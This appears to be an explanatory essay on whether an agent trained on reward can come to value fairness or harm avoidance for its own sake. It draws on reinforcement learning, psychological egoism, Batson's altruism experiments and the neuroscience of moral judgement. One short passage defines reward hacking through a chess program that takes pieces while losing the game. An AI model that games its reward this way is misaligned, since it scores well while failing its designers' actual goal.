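# Reward and moral value: can an agent trained on reward come to value fairness or harm for their own sake?

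## What are reward, value and moral evaluation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train robots to walk and programs to play the board game Go better than any human, and developers now use it to shape language models. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals and people learn what to pursue.

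Training agents on reward raises an old question about selfishness in a new form. People object to cruelty and unfair shares even when they lose nothing themselves. Could an agent trained on reward come to judge in this way and care about fairness for its own sake, or would it only ever act fairly to get reward? Much of the answer depends on what "reward", "value" and "egocentric" mean, and their technical meanings differ from their everyday ones.

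### Reward, return and policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, has an example in its chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes" about a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the robot is in a state, which in this case is just whether its battery is high or low. It picks one of three actions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. The environment then presents a new state and a reward. The robot gets 1 for every can and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

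The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers, and the reward signal is the number the robot receives after a particular action. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which can be as simple as a lookup table that lists an action for each situation. Training adjusts the policy.

A good policy can't just grab the largest reward on offer at each step, because actions also change which situations come next. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

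Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's battery is low, three steps remain in its shift and γ is 0.9. It recharges and gets 0, then searches and finds two cans, then searches again and finds one:

G₀ = 0 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.81 × 1) = 2.61

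If the robot had searched immediately, it might have found one can and then run out of battery. If the rescue ends the shift, that return is 1 + (0.9 × −3) = −1.7. If the discount factor γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and searching immediately would look better because its next reward is 1 rather than 0.

The value function is the agent's estimate of the return to expect from a situation, given the policy it follows. If we leave chance out of the example, the value of a low battery is 2.61 for a robot that recharges first and −1.7 for a robot that searches first. The values differ because the robots will act differently from the same situation.

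The robot has to learn these figures, commonly by temporal-difference learning. The agent compares its estimate for one situation with the reward that came next plus the discounted estimate for the following situation, then moves the old estimate towards that total. Haas, in her guide *Reinforcement learning*, likens this to correcting Monday's forecast of Saturday's weather by Tuesday's forecast, without waiting for Saturday. Suppose the robot's estimates all start at zero and it repeats the recharge-search-search shift, moving each estimate all the way to the new total as it goes. After one shift the estimate for the low-battery situation is still 0, because recharging earned nothing and the estimate for the next situation was still zero. It rises to 1.8 after the second shift and 2.61 after the third, as the reward for cans collected later is passed back to the recharging step that made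 collecting them possible.

### Why a value function is not a moral judgement

In the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto describe values as "predictions of rewards" and add that the only purpose of estimating them is to get more reward. In this setting, "value" means only predicted reward. Suppose the robot discovers that it can take cans from the sack of a man who lives on the deposits. The reward function counts only cans, so the value of approaching his sack rises. The higher value is an accurate prediction of reward, but it isn't a judgment about theft. If the designers subtracted 5 for every stolen can, the value of approaching the sack would fall, but it would still be a prediction of reward, even though the reward would now track a harm.

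Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, complain that writers on AI ethics overuse the word "value". They want writers to say whether something is good or bad, or right or wrong, and by which standard. They suggest that if the reward function represents the agent's self-interest, an action with a positive reward is good for the agent. An action can also be bad for the agent in the moment but good for it in the long run, if it is part of the best policy. They treat morality as a separate standard, by which an action in the agent's self-interest can still be wrong.

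Moral evaluation means judging an act or outcome by features such as harm or fairness to anyone affected, and not only by what it brings the judge. The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares the ability behind it to map-making. A foraging animal can map food egocentrically, as ahead and to its left, or by landmarks, as between the river and the rocks, which stays correct wherever the animal stands. Railton argues that infants learn to map their social world in both ways, and that ethical evaluation needs the kind of map that doesn't centre on oneself. Such a map represents how much something matters to other people, what one's own acts will do to them, and whether a third party is trustworthy. This seems necessary, but it can't be sufficient, because a good swindler also understands very well what matters to his victims, yet has no tendency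 to give their concerns weight of their own when he decides what to do.

Philosophers distinguish valuing something instrumentally, as a means to something else, from valuing it finally, as an end or for its own sake. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans is almost certainly not rewarding in itself, yet it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes recent work on human decisions, on which people may represent both the instrumental expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. This comes close to equating expected value with instrumental value and reward with final value, but the match is much less secure for a machine. If an engineer attaches a reward of 10 to grinding, training will favour grinding, but it does not directly follow that the machine will care about grinding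 as an end, or about anything at all.

The reward does not always capture what the engineer cares about. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them even if it loses the game. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

### Three senses of "egocentric"

The opening chapter of the textbook states that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximise its total reward, which readers can easily take to mean that the agent must be selfish. People who call reward egocentric may mean any of three things.

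A reward signal can be tied to an agent in three ways. First, the signal belongs to the agent in the sense that it adjusts only that agent's policy. Second, the reward function may depend only on what the agent itself gets, such as cans or money. The term "egocentric reward" is best kept for this second case. Third, the agent may take the signal as its aim, which it does if it represents the reward in some way and chooses actions because it expects them to increase that reward.

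Ownership does not bring dependence on one's own payoff with it. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), simulated agents gather berries on a grid and can throw them to one another. Some of the agents get an extra 0.4 when they improve the experience of whoever is worst off, and lose 0.4 when they could have done so and did something else. They also earn ordinary rewards for eating and surviving. The whole sum is the agent's own signal, but part of it depends on how somebody else is doing. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) has a purer case, in which agents learn to keep as many choices as possible open to others, without knowing what the others want. (The paper concedes that wider choice comes with no strict guarantee of serving the others' actual goals.)

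An agent does not necessarily aim at a reward just because the reward is its own. Reward determined every entry in the lookup table, but the finished table contains only situations and actions, and nothing that could count as wanting reward. The textbook's "sole objective" describes the problem that the designer has set. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that textbooks often present the user's goal as if it were the agent's.

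For more sophisticated agents, De Font-Reaulx (2026) compares reward to sight in a talk called *Evidentialism about Reward*. A signal on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. He proposes that reward signals in people and animals are likewise evidence about some more basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. This is a philosophical proposal that no experiment has settled. He also grants that the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes the same number both updates the agent and serves as its target. Still, the proposal only has to be coherent to show that a signal can update an agent without being its target.

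The remaining combinations can also occur. An engineer could count one robot's cans and use the count only to train a second robot. The count depends only on the first robot's payoff, but it isn't the first robot's signal, and the first robot need not aim at it. A pupil might want top marks from a teacher who gives marks for helping classmates. The pupil aims at the mark, which depends on how other people fare. A program whose training has ended might still try to please a scorer even though scores no longer change its policy, so it would aim at a score that isn't its own signal.

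### Ten units, with and without a veto

The ultimatum game shows why this matters. A proposer offers a way to divide ten units with a responder, who can accept the split or veto it, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the responder vetoes any offer below five, and the proposer knows it.

Consider two proposers. The selfish one cares only about its own share. The egalitarian one cares about its own share minus the gap between the two shares. (It has to care somewhat about its share. A proposer that cared about equality alone would be just as happy with a veto, which leaves both sides with an equal nothing.) Here is how each of them rates four possible offers:

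| Offer | Selfish, with veto | Egalitarian, with veto | Selfish, no veto | Egalitarian, no veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

With the veto, both proposers offer five. Without it, the problem becomes what economists call the dictator game, and the selfish proposer offers nothing while the egalitarian still offers five.

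Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, had people play both games. When the players divided real money, the results of the two games differed significantly, and doubling the sum did not change this. They concluded that fairness by itself could not explain the offers people make. Fairness could still be one motive among several.

However, this comparison can miss a weak concern for equality. A proposer that subtracts only a quarter of the gap rates keeping everything at 7.5 and an even split at 5, so without the veto it keeps everything, just as the selfish proposer does.

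Suppose two programs learn the game with the veto over thousands of rounds. One is rewarded with its own share, and the other with its own share minus the gap, a simple penalty for inequality. Both end up offering five and receiving a reward of five per round, so we can't distinguish them by their offers or rewards. Removing the veto may not distinguish them either, because a program that has learned only to offer five will keep doing so out of habit until more training changes it, whichever reward it was trained on. A convincing test of a learning agent's motives therefore has to rule out habit as well as self-interest.

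The question is how an agent that offers five because that earns reward differs from one that values the even split, and whether training on reward can produce the second. People sometimes ask whether reward can "ground" moral evaluation, but "ground" can mean either cause or justification. The cause of the offer is thousands of rounds in which low offers earned nothing. Its justification might be that neither party did anything to earn the ten units, so neither has the better claim. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a survey of AI research that draws the same distinction. A justification explains why a decision is a good one, and it may or may not do so by explaining how the system reached it. "It maximized the reward" is, they remark, an uninformative justification, though it may be a correct causal explanation.

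What an evaluation is about is distinct from its cause and its justification. The selfish proposer's evaluation is about its own share, while the egalitarian's is partly about the gap between shares. All three can vary separately. The selfish proposer's even split has the same justification as the egalitarian's, even though fairness plays no part in how the selfish proposer rates its options. If the responder had produced all ten units by its own work, the egalitarian program, with the same training and the same concern with the gap, would still rate five as the best offer, but it would be wrong about what is fair.

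## Is an agent selfish because its own reward moves it?

An old argument implies that even the egalitarian proposer in the ultimatum game is selfish. Training made an even split rewarding to it, so on this argument it gives away five units to get its own reward. The general view behind the argument is psychological egoism, which holds that people want only their own benefit for its own sake and want everything else as a means to it. A psychological egoist can accept that people are kind, as long as their kindness is a means to their own benefit. In a story from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Abraham Lincoln was defending the view when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought that this refuted him. Lincoln replied that he had saved them for his own peace of mind, which he would not have had all day if he had left the old sow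 worrying about them.

With reward in place of peace of mind, the argument runs:

1. An agent's own reward system causes everything the agent does.
2. Whatever an agent's own reward system causes it to do, it does for the sake of its own reward.
3. So an agent does everything for the sake of its own reward.
4. An agent that does everything for the sake of its own reward is selfish.
5. So every agent that has a reward system is selfish.

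People who argue in this way rarely state line 2, but line 3 doesn't follow without it. Line 1 is about what causes an action, whereas line 3 is about what the action is for. (Line 4 is also too quick. Someone who wants a well-earned nap that harms nobody is acting in her own interest, but she isn't selfish.)

### Butler's reply

The English bishop Joseph Butler answered the same argument in 1726. His opponents argued that because a man's desires are his own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying them, every desire is a kind of self-love. Butler replied that if we use the word this way, no creature could act from anything except self-love. The word would then cover revenge, thirst and charity alike, and we couldn't use it to distinguish what people want.

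Feinberg (1965), in *Psychological Egoism*, restated the reply for modern readers. The motive for any voluntary action comes from the agent, so whether the action is selfish depends on what the motive aims at, not where it comes from. He also found an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, while a person feels satisfied when they are pleased. If a woman wants a stranger to survive surgery and he does, her desire is satisfied even if she never hears about it and feels nothing.

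William James compared the mistake to thinking that a steamship sails in order to burn coal because it burns coal on every voyage. Similarly, thirst may exist only because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but a thirsty person wants water, not to spread her genes.

Butler also made a more ambitious argument. People enjoy eating food more than they would enjoy swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food, so the pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. Feinberg applied this to Lincoln, who would have gained no peace of mind from saving the piglets if he hadn't cared about them. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue in *Unto Others* (1998) that egoism could still be true. Lincoln did want the piglets to live, as Butler's argument implies, but he might have wanted this only as a way to get a quiet mind and not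 for its own sake.

So Butler refutes the numbered argument without showing that egoism is false. Egoism is false if anyone has even one desire, held for its own sake, for something other than their own benefit. That desire needn't be for someone else's good. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives as examples a desire to do one's duty and a desire that great works of art survive, neither of which is about anyone's well-being. The egalitarian proposer's concern with the gap between the shares seems to be similar. If the proposer cares about the gap for its own sake, it isn't an egoist, but that concern doesn't make it an altruist either, because closing a gap need not leave anyone better off.

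### What happens when the rewards stop?

Egoists can do better by arguing from how people come to care about others. Parents teach children to share by praising and scolding them, and Feinberg reports the egoist's suspicion that people behave well only when there is "something in it for them". Michael Slote looked for support in psychology in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964). Learning theorists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner held that people start with a few unlearned drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that reinforcement builds all their other motives from these. They also denied that the learned motives ever become independent of the drives. On the theory Slote describes, a learned motive dies out if every reward connected with the basic drives stops, so people have it only as a means to satisfying those drives.

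Suppose a boy visits his grandmother because his parents give him cake when he does, and by thirty he seems to care about her. On this theory his concern still depends on some reward, perhaps his family's approval, and would fade if all such rewards stopped. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued the opposite in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). One of his examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living, later became a wealthy banker, and longs for the sea as much as ever. He no longer needs the wages, so they can't be sustaining his longing. Likewise, the cake would explain how the grandson's concern began but not why he still has it.

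The obvious test of whether an agent is selfish is to remove its rewards and see whether it keeps helping others. The entry on egoism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes something similar, and adds that evidence for the egoist's prediction "has not been forthcoming". But a few unrewarded acts wouldn't tell us much, because people can benefit from a long pattern of altruistic acts even if no single act benefits them, as the psychologist Howard Rachlin argues. It is also hard to be sure that every reward has stopped. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, points out that people take pleasure in imagining that a desire comes true, which could sustain a wish for world peace for a lifetime.

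Garson's main point does more damage to the egoist, since it applies even if the grandson's concern does fade. He distinguishes two views:

- **Inferential hedonism:** people want anything other than pleasure only because they believe that it will bring them pleasure.
- **Reinforcement hedonism:** people can want all sorts of things for their own sake, but such a desire lasts only while it is in fact associated with pleasure, whatever they believe about the association.

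On the second view, the grandson can want his grandmother to be well for her own sake and still lose that desire if it stops being rewarding. Losing it would count against Allport, but it wouldn't show that the grandson had been using her.

A better test would change what he believes. If he visits to win approval, he should lose interest as soon as he learns that nobody will approve. If approval merely sustains his concern, the concern should fade only over many unrewarding visits, if at all. Habit could also keep him visiting on Sundays, so it would be useful to see whether he finds a new way to help when she moves into hospital.

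Psychologists have largely abandoned the behaviourist theory, and Slote claimed only that there was some reason to think it might be true. There is also evidence that not all helping is learned. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2007), who found that children as young as 14 months spontaneously help a person who seems to need it. An egoist could reply that children are born expecting to benefit from helping, but would then have to give up the claim that reinforcement taught them to expect this.

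Some philosophers think it matters whether a desire came from reward. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019), whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, class reward learning as an egoistic way of producing desires, because it evolved to serve the organism's own fitness. They still count a reward-learned desire for someone else's well-being as altruistic, but only "non-classically". This distinction may be useful in biology, but it doesn't make the grandson any more selfish, because his concern has the same object however he acquired it.

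### The reward theory of desire

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder connect reward with desire much more closely in their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to their reward theory of desire, to want something for its own sake is for the brain to treat it as a reward.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes a reward system in the brain that works much like temporal-difference learning. Its learning signal is positive when the animal receives more reward than the system predicted. In people and other mammals, Schroeder locates the system in circuits that use dopamine.

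Arpaly and Schroeder call something a reward if it triggers this kind of learning. In their example, Juan, a beginner, is dancing with an experienced partner. He steps back as she approaches, she smiles, and his brain releases a positive learning signal. Their theory implies that he wanted the smile in some sense, probably as a sign of her approval, which he wants for its own sake. The desire is a standing arrangement in his brain by which representing approval helps produce the signal, rather than the signal itself, so he can want approval even while asleep.

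A mere tendency to act is not a desire on this theory. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure from it and can't say why. The man doesn't seem to want the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, since being disposed to do something doesn't make it a reward.

Pober thinks desire depends on what the brain predicts will be rewarding, and he disagrees with theories that tie it to how the brain treats something on receipt. He describes Marge, who finds the thought of eating frog legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Those theories seem to imply that Marge wanted frog legs before she had ever tasted them. On Pober's account, she starts to want them once she has learned to expect the taste. On either account, at later dinner parties Marge wants frog legs, not a signal in her brain.

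The philosopher Carolyn Morillo drew an egoistic conclusion from the same system in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990). She argued, mainly from experiments on rats, that the brain's reward centre is also its pleasure centre. The internal event that drives action would then be a pleasure, and she held that people ultimately want these events because they find them satisfying in themselves. On her view, Juan would want his partner's approval only for the sake of an event in his own head. She admitted that this was "highly speculative".

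Schroeder disputes the neuroscience. Kent Berridge and colleagues manipulated rats' brains and found that an animal's motivation to get something can vary independently of its pleasure in getting it. Schroeder concluded that the reward and pleasure centres are distinct, although the first can activate the second indirectly. The evidence is less decisive against hedonism in people. Garson reports, from correspondence with Berridge, that nobody seems to have documented a person who strongly wants something while believing that it will bring no pleasure.

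But even if Morillo was right about the anatomy, her conclusion needs another step. Suppose the signal in Juan's brain is a pleasure. It still occurs in response to his partner's approval. Schroeder thinks the desire is for whatever the signal responds to, while Morillo thinks it is for the signal itself, and the location of pleasure in the brain doesn't show which of them is right. Morillo's reason is that people find these events satisfying, but people can enjoy something they weren't pursuing. She can't infer that Juan wants the event from the fact that it drives him without relying on line 2 of the numbered argument again.

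Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, gives pleasure a larger role than Schroeder does, but his account still doesn't require Morillo's conclusion. He argues that when a person imagines an option, her brain responds with some pleasure or displeasure, and this feeling becomes part of how she represents the option. Pleasure therefore enters into almost every decision. Carruthers thinks it carries information about an option's value, roughly as sensations carry information about the qualities of things, which is close to de Font-Reaulx's comparison of reward with sight. On this account, a woman who imagines her friend's recovery with pleasure is representing the recovery as worth having, and she may want the recovery itself.

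A reviewer of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found "a kind of psychological egoism" in their theory, because thoughts about what would be best can have no influence unless they are rewarding. That sounds selfish in ordinary speech, but Arpaly and Schroeder count a fair outcome as a reward for anyone who wants it for its own sake. The charge therefore means little more than that fairness can't move people who don't care about it. The reviewer's stronger objection is about reasoning, because the theory is incomplete if some desires come from a judgement about what is best rather than from reward learning, as they may.

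### Batson's experiments

None of this shows that people do want anything other than their own benefit for its own sake. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent years trying to find out whether they do. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) summarise tests of their empathy-altruism hypothesis, that feeling empathy for someone produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person.

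Any such test must allow for the fact that empathy could also make people help for their own benefit. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and helping stops the unpleasantness. Leaving stops it too, so Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, varied how easily people could leave. In their first experiment, 44 women each watched another student, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks on a live broadcast. It was actually a recording, and the shocks weren't real. Elaine was plainly distressed, and the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. Half of the participants knew they could leave after the first two rounds, while the others would have to keep watching if they refused. To vary empathy, the experimenters led half of each group to believe that Elaine shared their values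 and interests, and the other half that she was very different from them.

The share who offered to take the shocks was as follows:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most participants helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, which suggests that they wanted to spare themselves the sight. Those who thought she was similar helped at about the same rate either way, although the ones who were free to leave could have escaped the sight without taking any shocks. Each group had only 11 women, so the percentages are rough. But among those free to leave, 2 of 11 helped when Elaine seemed different and 10 of 11 helped when she seemed similar, a gap that is hard to explain by chance.

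Sober and Wilson accept that results like these refute simple forms of egoism, but Brunero (2002) recounts in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations* that they doubt the experiments refute egoism in general. A participant who leaves no longer has to watch Elaine, but may still feel guilty, and perhaps the women with more empathy expected to feel guiltier. Batson's group later tested this by giving participants a ready excuse for refusing, and found that those with high empathy still tended to help. But an egoist can always suggest another internal reward, such as the warm feeling of having helped.

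Sober and Wilson insist that a person who helps for an internal reward is not an altruist. They compare him to a heroin addict who can get heroin only by helping people. The addict may do a lot of good, but he does it to get heroin.

Brunero thinks the comparison fails. He contrasts two people who want their father to be healthy. Alice wants it as a means, because she believes it will make her mother happy. Barry gets a warm feeling from wanting it, but he doesn't want it as a means to anything, and he may not even have noticed that his desire produces the feeling. The addict is like Alice, because a belief about what helping will get him guides what he does. The warm feeling may help explain why Barry has his desire, but that doesn't make it a desire for the feeling. The same contrast applies to a learning agent that helps because it expects reward and one whose concern to help persists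 because reward has reinforced it, though we would need experiments to find out which of these training produces.

### The evolutionary argument

Sober and Wilson thought that psychological experiments couldn't rule out internal rewards, so they turned to how human motives evolved. They compared two mechanisms that could make parents look after their children. A hedonistic parent does whatever she believes will bring her the most pleasure and the least pain, while an altruistic parent does whatever she believes will most improve her children's welfare. They asked which mechanism natural selection was more likely to produce.

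Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that either mechanism was less available to evolution or used more energy, but they think the altruistic one is more reliable. A hedonistic parent looks after her child only if she believes that this will feel better than anything else she could do. If something more pleasant turns up, or if she happens not to find the child's illness upsetting, she won't look after the child. An altruistic parent doesn't depend on this extra belief. Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely egoistic motives. The strength of this argument depends on how often a hedonistic parent would lack the extra belief. If evolution made a child's crying painful enough to its parents, a hedonist might be nearly as reliable.

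Brunero objects that there is a third possibility. A parent might always want to do what she believes is best for her children, and do it, but have this desire only because acting on it brings internal rewards, such as freedom from guilt. She would behave exactly like the altruist, and since selection acts on behaviour, her kind of motive was just as likely to evolve. Sober and Wilson could reply that she would behave differently in some situations, but then experimenters could look for the difference, and social psychology could settle the question after all.

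This third parent is probably not an egoist, though. If the rewards work through her beliefs, she would stop caring once she thought that caring would no longer feel good. That is the hedonist's weakness, and selection would have worked against her too. If the rewards don't work through her beliefs, she is like Barry. They sustain her concern, but what she wants is for her children to do well.

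## What does reward learning explain about human morality?

Brunero's third parent shows that a concern for others could last because it is rewarding, but not how reward could create that concern. Neuroscientists have a detailed theory of how animals and people learn from reward what to pursue, and some psychologists now use it to explain why people recoil from hurting others.

### The reward prediction error

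The theory starts from the gap between what a learner expected and what it got. In temporal-difference learning, the method by which the can-collecting robot learned its values, this gap is the reward prediction error:

δ = R + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ (delta) is the error, R is the reward just received, γ is the discount rate, and V(now) and V(next) are the estimated values of the situations before and after the action. The learner adds a fraction of δ, called the learning rate, to V(now). When the robot recharges on its second shift, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 2) − 0 = 1.8. The error is positive even though no can has turned up, because recharging has put the robot in a situation with a higher estimated value.

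Wolfram Schultz found a signal very like δ when he recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys receiving drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice came. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the burst came at the cue, and the fully expected juice no longer caused one. If the juice didn't come, firing dropped at the moment it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that these neurons carry the prediction error.

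Recordings can't show that the dopamine signal causes learning, so Steinberg and colleagues (2013) triggered it artificially. Rats that already expect sugar after a sound learn very little about a lamp that comes on with the sound, because the sugar is no surprise. When the experimenters activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats learned much more about the lamp. Researchers still argue about what else dopamine does, but its role in this kind of learning is well supported.

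The formula doesn't restrict R to food or money. If a friend's smile acts as a reward, the same arithmetic raises the value of whatever led to the smile. The prediction error therefore explains how value spreads from rewards to the acts and situations that come before them, but not why anything was rewarding to begin with.

### Learned aversion to harm

Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a side track where it will kill one. Few would push a man in front of the trolley to save the same five. An older explanation was that reasoning favors saving the five, but emotion keeps people from pushing. Cushman (2013) finds this inadequate, because knowing that five lives are more than one doesn't motivate people unless they also value saving the five. He proposes that the reluctance to push and the motivation to save five both come from assigning value, the first to actions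 and the second to outcomes.

The distinction comes from machine learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, based on how that action has turned out before, and keeps no record of why. A model-based learner represents what leads to what and works out which action will have the best result. Suppose a boy has often pushed other children, seen them cry and been scolded. Pushing now has a low stored value for him. If a friend steps in front of a bicycle, that value still counts against pushing the friend out of the way, even though the boy would see that he should push if he thought about the consequences. On Cushman's account, a similar stored value makes people reluctant to push the man off the footbridge, but few people have learned an aversion to flipping switches that would protect the lone worker on the side track.

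Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, gives much the same explanation and adds a third system, a reflex that makes people hold back when they expect something bad. She describes the three systems as voting on each action, with the sum of their values setting the probability that a person chooses it.

Crockett suggests that people tend to break off a line of thought when it reaches something awful. This reflex could also explain why they judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Imagine two switches that would each save five people from a trolley. One diverts the trolley onto a man on a side track, and the other drops him through a trapdoor so that his body stops it. If each life counts for 1, flipping either switch is worth 5 − 1 = 4. On the side track, a person who breaks off at the man's death still counts the five, because they survive whether or not the trolley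 hits him, so flipping seems to be worth 5. With the trapdoor, the five survive only through his death, so a person who breaks off there leaves them out of the sum too. The explanation is ingenious, but it remains a hypothesis.

The best-known evidence for stored values of harmful acts comes from Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They recruited 108 people and asked some of them to perform five pretend attacks, among them hitting a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a fake trouser leg), firing a disabled handgun in his face and smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. Everyone knew that the acts were harmless. A second group watched someone else do the same things, and a third performed similar movements such as hammering an imaginary nail. The experimenters measured how far each person's blood vessels constricted, a response that tends to accompany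 threat. The average changes from rest, in units of vascular resistance, were:

| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless act | 29 | −28 |

If people were upset only because they imagined an injured victim, watching the actions should have affected them as much as performing them. The difference between watchers and performers was statistically significant, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. The physiological analysis left out 33 people because of equipment faults and other problems, and on a questionnaire the watchers reported feeling just as bad as the performers.

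Cushman and colleagues think the aversion to harmful acts may begin with other people's distress. A child hits someone, the victim cries, and the crying makes hitting unpleasant. Later, the movement alone feels unpleasant. If so, other people's distress caused the aversion, but the aversion is now to a kind of act, whether or not the act hurts anyone. It makes people tense even over a rubber knife. Cushman and colleagues warn that it may also fail to stop someone from signing a torture order, since signing doesn't look or feel like an assault. So reward learning may give people an aversion that involves neither calculating their own payoff nor caring about the victim.

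This aversion also seems to affect how people judge others. Cushman describes studies that asked people how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, or to see a football player break his leg. How upset they said they would be by acts like the stabbing strongly predicted whether they would condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they completed the two questionnaires two years apart, while their answers about injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

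Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people learn to find many acts aversive without judging them wrong. Someone who has burned herself on a stove may flinch from touching it, but she doesn't think touching it is immoral. Ayars also argues that there is little evidence for one of the account's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward will make different moral judgements. She adds that the account needs unsupported assumptions to explain why intentions matter. The first objection seems to me hard for Cushman's version of the theory to answer, because an aversion counts as moral evaluation only if it is about harm or some other morally relevant feature.

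### Does the brain value lives and money in the same way?

Reward learning would explain more of morality if the brain weighed moral outcomes with the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary ones. In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, Shenhav and Greene (2010) scanned people's brains while asking how acceptable it would be to sacrifice one person to save a larger group. They varied the size of the group and the chance that its members would die if nobody acted. Acting to save ten people who each have a 50% chance of dying saves five lives on average, while acting for forty people at 10% saves four. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the expected number of lives saved. Both regions also track the expected value of gambles for money. The researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that many of the regions they found play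 a similar role when people and animals choose between goods such as money and food.

Later reviews mostly agree. Greene and Young (2020) write that none of the neural systems known to shape moral thinking appears to be specifically moral, and *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025) assigns moral and non-moral values to one general system. But *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* reports a partial exception. Activity that reflected how bad it would be to harm one particular person appeared in moral choices but not in financial ones, whereas activity that reflected the number of people saved showed no such difference. The paper also points out that Shenhav and Greene studied objective quantities, such as probabilities and numbers of lives, which can't explain why people with the same facts have different moral preferences.

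Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute a common value for different goods, and that brain activity which seems to represent value may instead reflect things such as attention or the choice itself. People could learn directly what to do in each situation, much as the robot's lookup table does, without first putting a number on every option. If Hayden and Niv are right, human morality may have less in common with a value function than these studies imply, although reward could still have shaped it.

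Even if the circuits are shared, that is little evidence about whether people care for others as ends. The same region could track the expected number of lives saved whether a person wants those lives saved or wants to look good by saving them.

### What people will give up to spare a stranger pain

Participants have nothing at stake in a hypothetical trolley problem. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) used real money and real electric shocks. They assigned 80 pairs of strangers to the roles of decider and receiver, and neither knew who the other was. The decider chose between options such as 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half, but the decider always kept the money. Nobody else would learn what the decider had chosen,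 and the experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end.

Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* reports that, on average, people gave up 20p for each shock they spared themselves and 40p for each one they spared the other person. To add shocks, they wanted 30p for each one they received and 50p for each one the other person received. Someone who cared only about their own payoff would give up nothing to spare the other person.

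*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes the model that best fitted these choices. In the usual notation, the value of taking the more painful option is:

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) runs from 0, for someone indifferent to the shocks, to 1, for someone who would accept no extra shocks for any amount of money. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the receiver's. In the example above, the more harmful option brings £5 more and 3 more shocks. With κ at 0.5, it is worth 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the decider will tend to take it. With κ at 0.7, it is worth 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6, so the decider will tend to refuse. Most people had a higher κ for the receiver's pain than for their own. The κ for the receiver's pain is an other-regarding term that helps describe human choices, but the model does not explain why people give weight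 to that pain.

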